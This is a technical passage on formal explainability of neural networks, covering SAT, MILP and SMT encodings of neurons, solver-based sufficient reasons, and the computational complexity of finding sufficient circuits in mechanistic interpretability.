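The simplest neurons to encode in CNF are binarized ones, whose inputs and weights take only two values, such as −1 and 1. With these values, the product of an input and its weight is 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. The neuron fires when enough inputs match their weights, which is a cardinality constraint like the majority vote in a random forest.

Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs and fires if at least 50 agree. A counter like the one in the decision-tree encoding can express this, but the neuron must fire if and only if the count reaches 50, so the clauses have to encode both directions. This takes up to 5,000 variables and 20,000 clauses.

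Binary addition gives a much smaller encoding. A full adder takes three bits and outputs their sum as two bits. The lower bit, which is the parity of the three inputs, needs eight clauses, and the carry needs six. Adding 100 bits requires 97 adders, some with only two inputs, which use 194 variables and about 1,300 clauses in total. A few more clauses compare the result with 50.

The smaller formula is not necessarily easier to solve. Suppose the solver has set 50 inputs to agree and left the rest unassigned. The neuron must now fire, and with the counter, unit propagation derives this without another decision. With the adders, each parity bit stays undetermined until all its inputs have values, so the solver may have to make more decisions.

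A neuron that works with 8-bit numbers needs far more adders. Multiplying an 8-bit input by a known 8-bit weight means adding a shifted copy of the input for each 1 in the weight. A weight has four 1s on average, so each product contributes 32 bits, and 100 inputs contribute 3,200. Each full adder replaces three bits with two, so reducing all these bits to one number takes almost 3,200 adders. A single neuron therefore needs about 6,400 variables and 45,000 clauses. Negative weights barely change the count, and the ReLU adds only a few dozen clauses.

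For comparison, a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 neurons and 10 outputs has 8,040 weights. If every layer rounds its results to 8 bits, the formula has roughly 515,000 variables and 3.6 million clauses. Solvers routinely handle industrial formulas of that size, but this one consists mostly of parity bits and carries, on which clause learning works poorly.

### Encoding a neuron in linear constraints

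Mixed integer linear programming (MILP) combines linear constraints with variables that must be whole numbers. Let a be a neuron's weighted sum, y its output after the ReLU, and z a variable that must be 0 or 1. The encoder also needs a lower bound L < 0 and an upper bound U > 0 on a. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, use four constraints:

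- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ a
- y ≤ a − L(1 − z)
- y ≤ U·z

If z = 1, the constraints force y = a, so the neuron is active. If z = 0, they force y = 0 and a ≤ 0, so it is inactive. The variable z is the neuron's bit in the certificate. Once every z is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program.

A MILP solver starts by letting z take any value between 0 and 1. If this relaxed problem has no solution, the search ends without trying any pattern of ReLUs. The bounds determine how often this happens. For the neuron h, the sum lies between −1 and 1. When the sum is 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow anything up to 0.5. With looser bounds of −10 and 10, they would allow up to 5.

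For each feature, the encoder adds a 0/1 variable that must be 1 if the feature changes. The solver finds a nearest counterfactual by minimizing the sum of these variables. If the solver runs out of time, it can still report the best counterfactual it has found and a lower bound on the number of changes needed.

An SMT solver can take a neuron's definition almost as written. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf et al., 2026) encodes a ReLU as the term "if a > 0 then a, else 0". A SAT solver inside the SMT solver chooses the branches, and an arithmetic procedure checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. If they don't, the SAT solver learns a clause that excludes the conflicting choices.

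The table compares these encodings for one neuron with 100 inputs.

| Neuron | Encoding | New variables | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarized | CNF with a counter | up to 5,000 | up to 20,000 clauses |
| Binarized | CNF with adders | about 200 | about 1,300 clauses |
| 8-bit | CNF with adders | about 6,400 | about 45,000 clauses |
| Real-valued ReLU | MILP | 1 real, 1 binary | 4 linear constraints |
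| Real-valued ReLU | SMT | 1 real | 1 if-then-else term |

Linear constraints also make some counting arguments easy. In the pigeonhole problem, each of n + 1 pigeons must occupy at least one of n holes, and each hole can hold at most one pigeon. Adding the pigeons' constraints gives a total of at least n + 1, but adding the holes' constraints limits the same total to n. Linear programming detects this contradiction at once, whereas clause learning takes exponential time.

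MILP and SMT encodings of this kind describe a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but actual networks round. A proof about the idealized network could therefore fail for the actual one on an input very close to a decision boundary. The 8-bit CNF encoding is exact for a network that runs on 8-bit numbers. SMT solvers can also reason about floating-point arithmetic, but Kolárik and colleagues call sound solving much more challenging in that case.

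### SAT against SMT on spiking networks

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) compared propositional and arithmetic encodings of the same networks. A spiking neuron receives 0s and 1s over several time steps and adds them to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron outputs a 1 and the total resets to zero. Kar and colleagues trained networks with weights of 0 or 1 to distinguish MNIST's handwritten 1s, 5s and 9s. They used the deletion algorithm to find subset-minimal sufficient reasons among the 784 pixels.

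| Hidden neurons | Time, SAT | Time, SMT | Pixels in the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.1 hours | 192 s | 98 |
| 16 | 5.8 hours | 483 s | 214 |
| 32 | 10.7 hours | 491 s | 164 |

SMT was between 40 and 200 times as fast as the propositional encoding, but that encoding was a poor one. It uses an "or" over all sets of inputs large enough to make the neuron fire, instead of a counter. For a neuron with 100 connected inputs and a threshold of 10, there are more than 17 trillion sets of exactly 10 inputs. Both versions also ran in the SMT solver Z3. The experiment therefore shows how much an encoding matters, but not how a leading SAT solver would perform with a compact one.

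Kar and colleagues argue that their algorithm scales because the number of solver calls is linear in the number of input neurons. But their SAT times show that this is not enough, because nothing limits how long each call takes. Similarly, membership in NP guarantees a formula of polynomial size, but it doesn't guarantee that a solver will handle that formula well.

For networks with weights of −1, 0 or 1 that classify all ten digits, Kar and colleagues report only SMT times. The average times ranged from 16 minutes to an hour, and the reasons had 280 to 437 pixels. The largest network, with 128 hidden neurons, was the fastest to explain, so the number of neurons alone doesn't predict the time.

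They also tested SHAP, a popular heuristic that scores features by sampling. On average, 47% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant had only zero-weight connections to the hidden layer, so they could not affect the output. Taking a million samples instead of 10,000 lowered the share from 57% to 37%. An exact subset-minimal reason can never contain such a pixel, because the deletion algorithm would remove it.

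### Settling ReLUs before the solver starts

In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva used a MILP solver to apply the deletion algorithm to ReLU networks. Two papers from 2026 use their method as a baseline and speed it up without changing the explanations it returns.

Gomes and colleagues try interval arithmetic before each solver call. For the approved applicant (1,1,1) in the loan network, the algorithm tests whether the house is necessary by letting x1 range over [0,1] and keeping the other values fixed. The sum 1 − x1 − x2 then lies in [−1,0], so h is 0, x3 − h is 1, and approval is certain. The algorithm therefore drops the house without calling the solver. When it tries to drop the guarantor too, h and x3 − h both range over [0,1], so the intervals don't determine the decision. The solver then finds a counterexample, the applicant with no house and no guarantor, so the guarantor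 stays.

Intervals can also be wider than necessary, because interval arithmetic doesn't track how the neurons' values depend on each other. Suppose x1 lies in [0, 0.7], x2 lies in [0.2, 0.5], and two neurons output x1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2). Their separate maximums are 1.2 and 0.5, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.7 for their sum. But the first neuron is largest when x2 is high and the second when x2 is low, so the true maximum is only 1.4. A success with intervals is therefore always correct, but a failure is inconclusive. After a failure, Gomes and colleagues pass the intervals to the MILP solver as tighter bounds, which removes the binary variable for any ReLU whose interval lies entirely on one side of 0.

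For a network with six layers of 12 neurons, trained on small digit images with 64 features, this reduced the total time for 180 inputs from 3,505 to 376 seconds. For a network with six layers of eight neurons, trained on MNIST, the time for 20 images fell from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds, or about two minutes per image. Smaller networks often took longer. With four layers of eight neurons on MNIST, the time rose from 1,456 to 2,444 seconds.

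Gomes and colleagues also report that the solver ran for only 0.13 seconds of the 2,513. This is hard to believe, because intervals can only show that a pixel is unnecessary, so every pixel in the final reason needs a solver call. The total times are safer to rely on. If the solver figure is right, calculating intervals and rebuilding constraints took almost all of the remaining time, although the paper describes that overhead as minimal.

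*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) splits the input domain instead, cutting a feature's range in half and solving a separate problem for each half. Narrower ranges give tighter bounds, so more ReLUs have a known state. A value is unnecessary if the network gives the original output throughout both halves, and necessary otherwise. The halves cover the whole range, so the explanation stays exact. But the number of problems doubles with each feature split, so splitting three features creates eight problems.

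The table gives total times for networks with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. In the last column, Queiroz and colleagues halved three randomly chosen features.

| Dataset | Features | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 4 layers, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 14 | 32 s | 150 s | 6,156 s | 3,867 s |
| Heart-Statlog | 13 | 10 s | 70 s | 3,318 s | 1,974 s |
| Glass | 9 | 6 s | 39 s | 218 s | 171 s |
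| Hepatitis | 19 | 4 s | 16 s | 463 s | 626 s |
| Auto | 25 | 13 s | 56 s | 387 s | 460 s |

Halving helped on three of the datasets and hurt on the other two. The growth with depth is far larger than either effect. Going from 32 to 64 hidden neurons made explanations for the Australian data take about 190 times as long, although the number of features stayed the same. The Auto data has the most features, but its four-layer network was among the faster ones to explain.

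These results go beyond the standstill that Marques-Silva reported in 2022, but the networks are still tiny.

### Explanations that hold only for small changes

Another way to settle ReLUs is to weaken what the explanation guarantees. VeriX+, a tool from 2024, lets the open pixels change only by a small distance ε. Few ReLUs switch state within that region, so the queries become easier. VeriX+ passes them to Marabou, an exact network verifier, and tests pixels in batches to make fewer calls. The resulting set is subset-minimal, but it guarantees the output only for images close to the original. A completion that changes an open pixel from black to white can still change the output.

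*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same restriction and replaces most of the exact checks with bounds. For each rival class, it calculates a linear upper bound on how far the rival's output could exceed the predicted class's output. Each pixel that may vary adds a fixed amount to this bound. Any group of pixels can vary together as long as the bound stays at or below 0 for every rival.

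Checking features separately is not enough to show that they can vary together. For the applicant (1,1,1), approval is certain if either the house or the guarantor varies alone, but not if both do. FAME greedily picks a group of pixels to free, choosing those that add least to the limits. It then recalculates the limits for a smaller region, where they are tighter, and looks for more pixels to free. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels one by one.

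The result is sufficient within the ε region but minimal only with respect to the bounds, so an exact verifier might remove more pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore offer a final step, in which a quick search for misclassified images identifies pixels that must stay and VeriX+ checks the rest.

The experiments used four networks and a laptop-class processor, with ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign images. The fully connected networks (FC) have two hidden layers of 10 neurons. The convolutional networks (CNN) first apply small filters across the image. Each table cell gives the average explanation size and the average time.

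| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| MNIST, CNN | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| GTSRB, FC | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| GTSRB, CNN | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

On these networks, FAME's sets would be only slightly larger without the last step, which makes them exactly minimal. That step removed about nine pixels on the MNIST convolutional network and less than one on each of the others. On the GTSRB convolutional network, it took over two minutes and removed no pixels on average, so it only confirmed that the sets were already minimal.

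Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations, but its explanations are larger than VeriX+'s on the fully connected GTSRB network. On the same network, one round of freeing pixels gave explanations of 243 features, and repeated rounds gave 333. More rounds should only free more pixels, and they don't explain the difference.

### A residual network on CIFAR-10

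The largest network in these studies, ResNet-2B, has five convolutional layers and more than 4,000 ReLUs, and classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The full VeriX+ procedure with Marabou consistently ran out of time or memory on it. FAME finished on every image it processed, taking about 32 minutes on average on a data-centre graphics processor, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 2/255.

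A single round freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, because the bounds are too loose on a network this deep. Repeated rounds freed 476. Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of 241 for the complete procedure, which conflicts with the 476 because the later steps can only free more pixels. The explanation keeps 548 or 783 pixels, depending on which figure is right. Nobody can say how many of them are unnecessary without an exact verifier that can handle the network.

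Kolárik and colleagues fix selected hidden ReLUs as active or inactive, which fills in part of the certificate in advance. This makes the problem easier but can shrink the region that an explanation covers. For other neurons, they only suggest which state the solver should try first. Their explanations are formulas over the features instead of sets of feature values, so they can express conditions such as "the sum of these two pixels is at least 0.8". Kolárik and colleagues report explaining deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle, and they describe the formulas as large and complex.

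The methods differ in what they guarantee:

| Method | Values allowed for open features | Subset-minimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Kar and colleagues, SAT or SMT | any | yes |
| Gomes and colleagues, MILP with intervals | any | yes |
| Queiroz and colleagues, MILP with halved ranges | any | yes |
| VeriX+ | within ε | yes, within ε |
| FAME | within ε | only with respect to its bounds |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | within ε | yes, within ε |
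| Kolárik and colleagues, SMT | any that satisfy the formula | does not apply |

The three methods that return subset-minimal reasons and let open features take any value were tested on networks with at most 128 hidden neurons.

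## A sufficient circuit for one input to a neural network

The explanations so far consist of features of the input. In circuit discovery, researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look for the neurons that produce a given behaviour. They hypothesise that a network implements each capability in a small part of itself. If 30 of a network's thousands of neurons, run alone, give the same output as the whole network, a person can study only those 30.

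Adolfi and colleagues formalized circuit discovery as a set of queries about multilayer perceptrons and determined the complexity of many of them. Finding a small sufficient circuit for one input is NP-complete, so they suggest borrowing techniques that work well for SAT. They did not build an encoding or run a solver, but working out an encoding by hand shows how large the formulas become.

### The query and its certificate

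Given a network M, an input x and a number u, the query is whether M contains a circuit of at most u neurons that has the same output as M on x. The circuit keeps all connections between its neurons, and removed neurons output 0. It must include every input and output neuron, and these count towards u.

The certificate is the circuit. The checker counts the circuit's neurons, sets all others to 0, runs the network once on x and compares the outputs. The query is therefore in NP. One run is enough because x is given and the removed neurons all output 0, whereas the Sigma-2-complete query about a smallest sufficient reason leaves some input features free to vary.

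Many researchers criticize the choice of 0 as arbitrary, because a neuron might never output 0 when the whole network runs. Replacing a removed neuron's output with its average over many inputs keeps the query in NP, since the replacement is still one known number. If the circuit has to work for every value the removed neurons could take, the query contains a "for all" again.

Membership also depends on the network finishing in a single pass. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) defined similar sets of neurons for networks that fire over a series of time steps. Such a network can go through exponentially many states, so checking a proposed circuit by running it may no longer be fast.

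### The reduction from Clique

Adolfi and colleagues prove hardness by a reduction from Clique, the problem of finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph. The network has one input neuron, a neuron for each node of the graph, a neuron for each edge, and one output neuron. When the input is 1, every node neuron fires. An edge neuron fires only if the neurons for both ends of the edge fire. A clique of k nodes has k(k−1)/2 edges, and the output neuron fires if at least that many edge neurons fire.

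The bound u is k + k(k−1)/2 + 2. For k = 4, this allows four node neurons and six edge neurons besides the input and output neurons. To make the output neuron fire, a circuit needs six edge neurons and the node neurons at both ends of each edge. Three nodes have at most three edges between them, and with five nodes the bound allows only five edge neurons. The circuit must therefore have exactly four nodes with six edges between them, which form a clique.

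The proof does not address graphs with fewer than k(k−1)/2 edges. For these graphs, the full network and a circuit with no hidden neurons both output 0. The answer is therefore "yes", even though the graph has no clique of k nodes. The translation can detect these graphs by counting edges first, so the theorem still holds.

### Encoding a network with three hidden neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and neurons that output 1 if they fire and 0 otherwise:

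- h1 fires if x1 + x2 ≥ 2
- h2 fires if x1 ≥ 1
- h3 fires if x1 − x2 ≥ 1
- the output neuron fires if 2h1 + 2h2 − 2h3 ≥ 2

On the input (1,1), h1 and h2 fire and h3 doesn't, so the output neuron's sum is 4 and the network outputs 1. The encoding has a variable s1, s2 or s3 for each hidden neuron, which is true if the circuit keeps it. The sum in the circuit is then 2s1 + 2s2, which is at least 2 exactly when

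(s1 OR s2)

is true. The variable s3 doesn't appear because h3 contributes nothing on this input.

With u = 4, the inputs and the output take up three places, which leaves room for at most one hidden neuron. The clauses (NOT s1 OR NOT s2), (NOT s1 OR NOT s3) and (NOT s2 OR NOT s3) add this limit to the formula. It then has two satisfying assignments, one with only h1 and one with only h2. With u = 3, the formula is unsatisfiable. A MaxSAT solver can find a smallest circuit directly if (NOT s1), (NOT s2) and (NOT s3) are soft clauses.

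The two smallest circuits work differently. The neuron h1 checks both inputs, whereas h2 only copies x1, and a query about only the input (1,1) can't show which circuit better describes the network. Without the size bound, six of the eight sets of hidden neurons are sufficient. Adolfi and colleagues prove that counting the sufficient circuits for one input is #P-complete. They also point out that redundancy may make circuits easier to find but leaves more competing explanations of the same behaviour.

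We don't need a solver for a network with one hidden layer and one output neuron. The circuit always keeps the inputs, so we know how much each hidden neuron adds to the final sum if we keep it. If the output neuron fires, we keep the neurons with the largest positive contributions until the sum reaches the threshold. If it doesn't fire, we start from the empty circuit and, if the sum isn't already below the threshold, add the neurons with the most negative contributions until it is.

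The query is hard even with one hidden layer if the network has many output neurons. Any graph can be turned into a network with a hidden neuron for each node and an output neuron for each edge. All the hidden neurons fire, and each output neuron fires if the hidden neuron for at least one end of its edge does, so every output of the full network is 1. To reproduce that, a circuit has to keep the hidden neuron for at least one end of every edge, so finding the smallest circuit solves Vertex Cover.

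### Arithmetic inside the formula

In a deeper network, whether a neuron fires can depend on which earlier neurons the circuit keeps. Suppose h1 and h2 also feed a neuron g in a second hidden layer, which fires if h1 + h2 ≥ 2. On (1,1), g fires in the full network but falls silent if the circuit drops either of them. The encoding therefore needs one variable for keeping g, sg, and another for its activity, ag:

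- (NOT ag OR sg), (NOT ag OR s1), (NOT ag OR s2)
- (ag OR NOT sg OR NOT s1 OR NOT s2)

Later layers use ag instead of a constant. If neurons can output numbers other than 0 and 1, as ReLUs can, the formula needs a multi-bit binary number for each activity and adders to compute the sums.

We can estimate the size for a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs and 10 outputs. Assume that weights and activities have 8 bits and that each full adder takes 14 clauses, as in the encoding of an 8-bit neuron above. The cost of a weight depends on what the encoder knows about the number it multiplies:

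- Weights into the first hidden layer cost nothing, because the input is given and the encoder can calculate the sums in advance.
- Weights between the hidden layers multiply a known activity. The product has 16 bits, about half of them 1s, and each 1 becomes the variable for keeping the neuron. That takes about 8 adders.
- Weights into the output layer multiply an unknown 8-bit activity, which takes about 32 adders.

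| Weights | Number | Clauses per weight | Clauses in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the first hidden layer | 78,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Between the hidden layers | 10,000 | about 110 | 1.1 million |
| Into the output layer | 1,000 | about 450 | 450,000 |

The ReLUs, the comparison of the outputs and the bound on the circuit's size add comparatively little to the formula, which has roughly 1.6 million clauses and 220,000 variables in total. A query about the same network's features would need arithmetic for all 89,400 weights, or about 40 million clauses. The circuit formula is much smaller because the input is given.

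A solver would be useful because there are 2^200 possible circuits, and a formula of 1.6 million clauses is well within the range of current solvers. But almost all of the clauses encode adders, on which clause learning works poorly. A MILP solver may do better, and would need 200 binary variables for the choice of neurons and at most 100 for the states of the second layer's ReLUs.

The size of the formula alone rules out this encoding for a language model. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 85 million weights in its transformer layers and uses each one once per token. With a prompt of 15 tokens and 450 clauses per weight, the formula has about 570 billion clauses and takes up about 8 terabytes, while solvers routinely handle tens of millions of clauses. This estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic and leaves out the steps where the model multiplies two unknown numbers, as it does in attention.

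Choosing larger units barely reduces the size of the formula. If a user treats each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks as one unit, the formula has only 156 variables for the choice of a circuit, but it must still encode what every later layer computes for each choice. Limiting the choice to late layers shrinks the formula much more, because everything before the first removable unit is then constant.

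### Removing, clamping and patching neurons

Adolfi and colleagues classify several other queries about one input. Clamping a neuron means fixing its output at a chosen value. Patching means running the network on one input while giving some neurons the activities they have on another input.

| Yes/no query for a given input | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Do some u or fewer neurons give the network's output alone? | NP-complete |
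| Does removing some u or fewer neurons change the output? | NP-complete |
| Does clamping some u or fewer neurons to a given value change the output? | NP-complete |
| Does patching some k or fewer neurons from a second input produce that input's output? | NP-complete |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k or fewer neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete |
| Do at least k neurons respond to every input in one list and to none in another? | P |

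The last query concerns "grandmother neurons", which respond to a single concept. It is easy because the program only has to run the network on each input and look at one neuron at a time.

In the small network, removing any one hidden neuron leaves the output on (1,1) unchanged, but removing h1 and h2 together changes it. The smallest ablation that changes the output therefore has two neurons, and the output is robust to any single removal. On the input (1,0), h2 and h3 fire, the output neuron's sum is 0, and the network outputs 0. Patching either h1 or h3 with its activity from (1,1) raises the sum to 2 and switches the output to 1.

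All these queries can share most of an encoding. The ablation formula requires a different output and limits the number of neurons removed instead of the number kept. The robustness query uses the same formula but allows removals only from the given set, and its answer is "yes" if the formula is unsatisfiable.

### Fixed depth, small circuits and approximation

Limiting the network's depth does not make a small sufficient circuit easy to find. The network in the Clique proof always has four layers, one input, one output and connection weights of 0 or 1, and the size of the circuit depends only on k. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm runs in polynomial time apart from a factor that depends only on these quantities. Keeping u small is therefore not enough to make the search easy. There are already more than 10^16 ways to choose 10 of 200 neurons.

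The query becomes tractable if the network has few neurons, since a program can then try every circuit. The robustness query is tractable even in a large network if the user asks about only a small set of neurons. For a set of 20 suspicious neurons, a program can test every combination in about a million runs.

Adolfi and colleagues also prove limits on approximation. No polynomial-time algorithm for ablation, clamping or patching can guarantee a set within any constant factor of the smallest, again under a standard assumption. For sufficient circuits, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the smallest size unless P = NP.

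The proof for sufficient circuits seems to need an extra condition. It uses a network with NOT gates, and a NOT gate outputs 1 when it has no input, so a circuit can drop the neurons that represent the graph's nodes and still give the right output. Such a circuit doesn't correspond to a solution to Vertex Cover, as the proof requires. The proof works if every kept neuron must receive a connection from another kept neuron. For networks with many outputs, the conclusion holds without this condition, because the network with one output neuron per edge gives the same result when each node in the graph has a limited number of edges.

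### Quasi-minimal circuits

Because these queries are so hard, Adolfi and colleagues propose a weaker goal, the quasi-minimal circuit. This is a sufficient circuit with one neuron, called the breaking point, whose removal from the circuit changes the output. The other neurons may all be unnecessary.

A program can find such a circuit with binary search. It puts the neurons in some order and searches over how many to remove from the start. Removing none gives the right output and removing all of them gives a wrong one, so at some point removing one more neuron changes the output from right to wrong. Each run of the network halves the range left to search, so a million neurons take about 20 runs.

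For the small network on (1,1), suppose the removal order is h1, h2, h3. Removing h1 leaves the output at 1, and removing h2 as well changes it to 0. The program returns the circuit containing h2 and h3, with h2 as the breaking point, although h3 does nothing on this input. With the order h3, h1, h2, it returns a circuit containing only h2. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using gradients or other heuristics to choose an order that leads to smaller circuits.

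The algorithm assumes that removing all the hidden neurons changes the output. On (1,0), the small network outputs 0, and the output neuron still outputs 0 with nothing feeding it, so the search has no wrong output to start from. The smallest sufficient circuit therefore has no hidden neurons, which is correct but doesn't explain how the network produces its output.

The deletion algorithm doesn't guarantee a subset-minimal result when it is applied to neurons instead of feature values. This is because adding neurons to a sufficient circuit can make it insufficient when removed neurons output 0. On (1,0), the circuit with no hidden neurons is sufficient, adding h2 makes the output wrong, and adding h3 as well makes it right again. If the algorithm tries to remove h3 first, it has to keep h3, because h2 would otherwise make the output neuron fire. It then removes h2 and h1 and returns a circuit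 with h3 as its only hidden neuron, even though the circuit with no hidden neurons is also sufficient.

Repeating the pass until nothing changes would remove h3, but this doesn't guarantee a subset-minimal circuit. In an example from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), three neurons output ReLU(x), ReLU(x) and x. The network subtracts the second from the first and adds the third, so for x between 0 and 1 it outputs x. Removing any one neuron changes the output, but removing the first two together does not. Adolfi and colleagues list the complexity of finding a subset-minimal circuit of any size for one input as an open problem.

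### Heuristics for language models

Circuit discovery on language models relies on heuristics that run the model instead of encoding it. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the main approaches. The most direct replaces one activity at a time and measures the effect on the output, which takes a run for every candidate connection. Attribution patching estimates these effects from gradients, so a few passes through the model per example cover all connections. Other methods learn which connections to keep by gradient descent, and have scaled to a model with 13 billion parameters.

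Yin and colleagues use sparse linear regression to predict a model's later activations from its earlier ones. This needs only one forward pass per example, and they apply it to models with up to 9 billion parameters. They report circuits about as accurate as those from attribution patching, with much less computation. But the regression looks for dependencies between components and doesn't test whether the resulting circuit reproduces the model's output. They acknowledge that methods that learn what to keep optimize directly for reproducing the output.

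These methods usually look for one circuit that works on average over many examples of a task, whereas the query is about one input. None of them proves that its circuit is the smallest. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues published an algorithm that removes components one at a time if the effect on the output is small. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a polynomial-time algorithm like this is unlikely to find minimal circuits but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones, which would explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts and vary with the settings. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on the algorithm's circuits.

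### Solver runs on circuit queries

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published results from running a SAT or MaxSAT solver on an encoding of the query about one input, so the suggestion that SAT techniques might work for it is untested.

In *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming*, ElAraby, Wolf and Carvalho (2020) used an exact solver on a related problem, minimizing the number of neurons that a network must keep to maintain its overall accuracy. To make this scale, they used auxiliary networks to calculate the importance of neurons separately for each layer. This avoids the dependence between layers that makes the formulas above so large.

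Hadad and colleagues come closest, since they use the MaxSAT solver RC2 to look for smallest circuits. They require more of a circuit, because its output must stay within a tolerance of the network's output for every input in a small region. A network verifier checks this condition, and the MaxSAT formula doesn't encode any of the network's arithmetic.

Their algorithm uses the verifier to test which groups of up to three components break the circuit when removed from the full network. Every sufficient circuit should contain at least one component from each such group, so each group becomes a clause. For the small network on (1,1), the group h1 and h2 gives (s1 OR s2), the same clause as the direct encoding. RC2 then finds the smallest set that satisfies all the clauses. No sufficient circuit is smaller than this set, so if the verifier accepts it, the set is a smallest sufficient circuit.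 Most of the computation goes into the tests, since 100 components have 166,750 groups of up to three.

This reasoning fails if adding neurons can break a circuit. On (1,0), removing h3 from the small network changes the output, so the algorithm would treat h3 as necessary, although a circuit with no hidden neurons is sufficient. Hadad and colleagues avoid the problem by also requiring the circuit to work for every combination of values that the removed components could take on inputs from a region. They prove that adding components then never breaks a circuit, provided any values the components can take separately can also occur together. Trained networks won't generally meet this condition exactly, because their neurons share inputs. In the small network, for example, h1 and h3 never fire together. But in the experiments, no circuit was smaller than the lower bound, and some matched it.

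Hadad and colleagues also compared two versions of a single deletion pass on image classifiers. One tests each removal on sampled inputs, and the other uses the verifier to check each removal over the whole region. The units are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. TaxiNet contains images used to steer taxiing aircraft. All the circuits found with the verifier stay within the tolerance throughout the region, and the third column gives the share of circuits found by sampling that do the same.

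| Dataset | Size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The verified circuits have on average only one to three more units than the sampled ones, but each takes between 3 and 50 minutes to find, while sampling takes less than a third of a second. Most of the sampled circuits fail to match the network on some input close to the ones on which they were found.

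## A sufficient circuit for all inputs

A circuit that gives a network's output on one input may give the wrong output on another, so understanding how the network works in general requires a circuit that is right on every input. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit global. They prove that deciding whether a network has a global sufficient circuit of at most u neurons is Sigma-2-complete, whereas the same query about a single input is NP-complete.

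### The three-neuron network on all four inputs

The small network from the previous section outputs 1 if 2h1 + 2h2 − 2h3 ≥ 2. It has two binary inputs, so we can list all four cases a global circuit has to get right. As before, s1, s2 and s3 are true if the circuit keeps the corresponding hidden neuron.

| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output | Condition on the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
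| (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | NOT s2 OR s3 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | s1 OR s2 |

On (1,0), h2 alone would make the output neuron fire, so a circuit that keeps h2 must also keep h3 to cancel it. The four inputs together give

(s1 OR s2) AND (NOT s2 OR s3).

The circuit with only h2 was one of the two smallest circuits for (1,1), but it fails on (1,0). The circuit with only h1 works on all four inputs because h1 computes x1 AND x2, as the full network does. The pair h2 and h3 also works, since h2 copies x1 and h3 subtracts it when x2 is 0. Neither h2 nor h3 works alone, so the pair is subset-minimal, but it is not smallest because h1 alone is enough.

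### One copy of the formula for each input

For larger networks, an encoder can do the same thing by making a copy of the single-input formula for each possible input. All the copies share the variables that record which neurons are kept, because the circuit must be the same for every input, but each copy has its own variables for the neurons' activities. With n binary features there are 2^n copies.

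The example network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs needed about 1.6 million clauses for one input. Five binary features would require 32 copies of that encoding, one per input, or about 50 million clauses, which is near the top of what solvers handle routinely. Twenty features would require more than 1.6 trillion clauses, and 784 binary pixels would require 2^784 copies, or about 10^236.

The encodings for counterfactuals avoided such copying by leaving the features as variables, but doing that here wouldn't identify a circuit that works on all inputs. A solver looks for values of all the variables at once, so it would return a circuit and a single input on which the circuit is right, such as h2 with (1,1). If the formula required different outputs instead, the solver would return a circuit and an input on which it is wrong.

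The input features can be left open once someone has proposed a circuit. The formula then contains both the network and the circuit, gives them the same open input and requires their outputs to differ. If it is unsatisfiable, the circuit is global. For the circuit with only h2, the solver would return (1,0) as a counterexample. For the network with 784 binary pixels, this formula has roughly 14 million clauses, by the same estimates as before. Checking a circuit on all 10^236 inputs therefore takes one formula of ordinary size. The exponential growth comes from also having to search for the circuit.

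### The hardness proof

The query is in Sigma-2 because it has the form "there is a circuit such that, for all inputs, running the circuit and running the network give the same output". To prove that it is also Sigma-2-hard, Adolfi and colleagues reduce another problem to it. In that problem, we are given a formula that is an "or" of terms and is always true, and we must decide whether some k of the terms are enough to keep it always true.

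The OR of the terms (x1 AND x2), (x1 AND NOT x2), (x1) and (NOT x1) is true for every assignment, and the last two terms are enough to keep it true. The first two terms with (NOT x1) are also enough, and none of these three can be removed, but the set is larger. Checking any such set means considering every assignment, so the problem is to decide whether there is a small enough set whose OR is true for all assignments.

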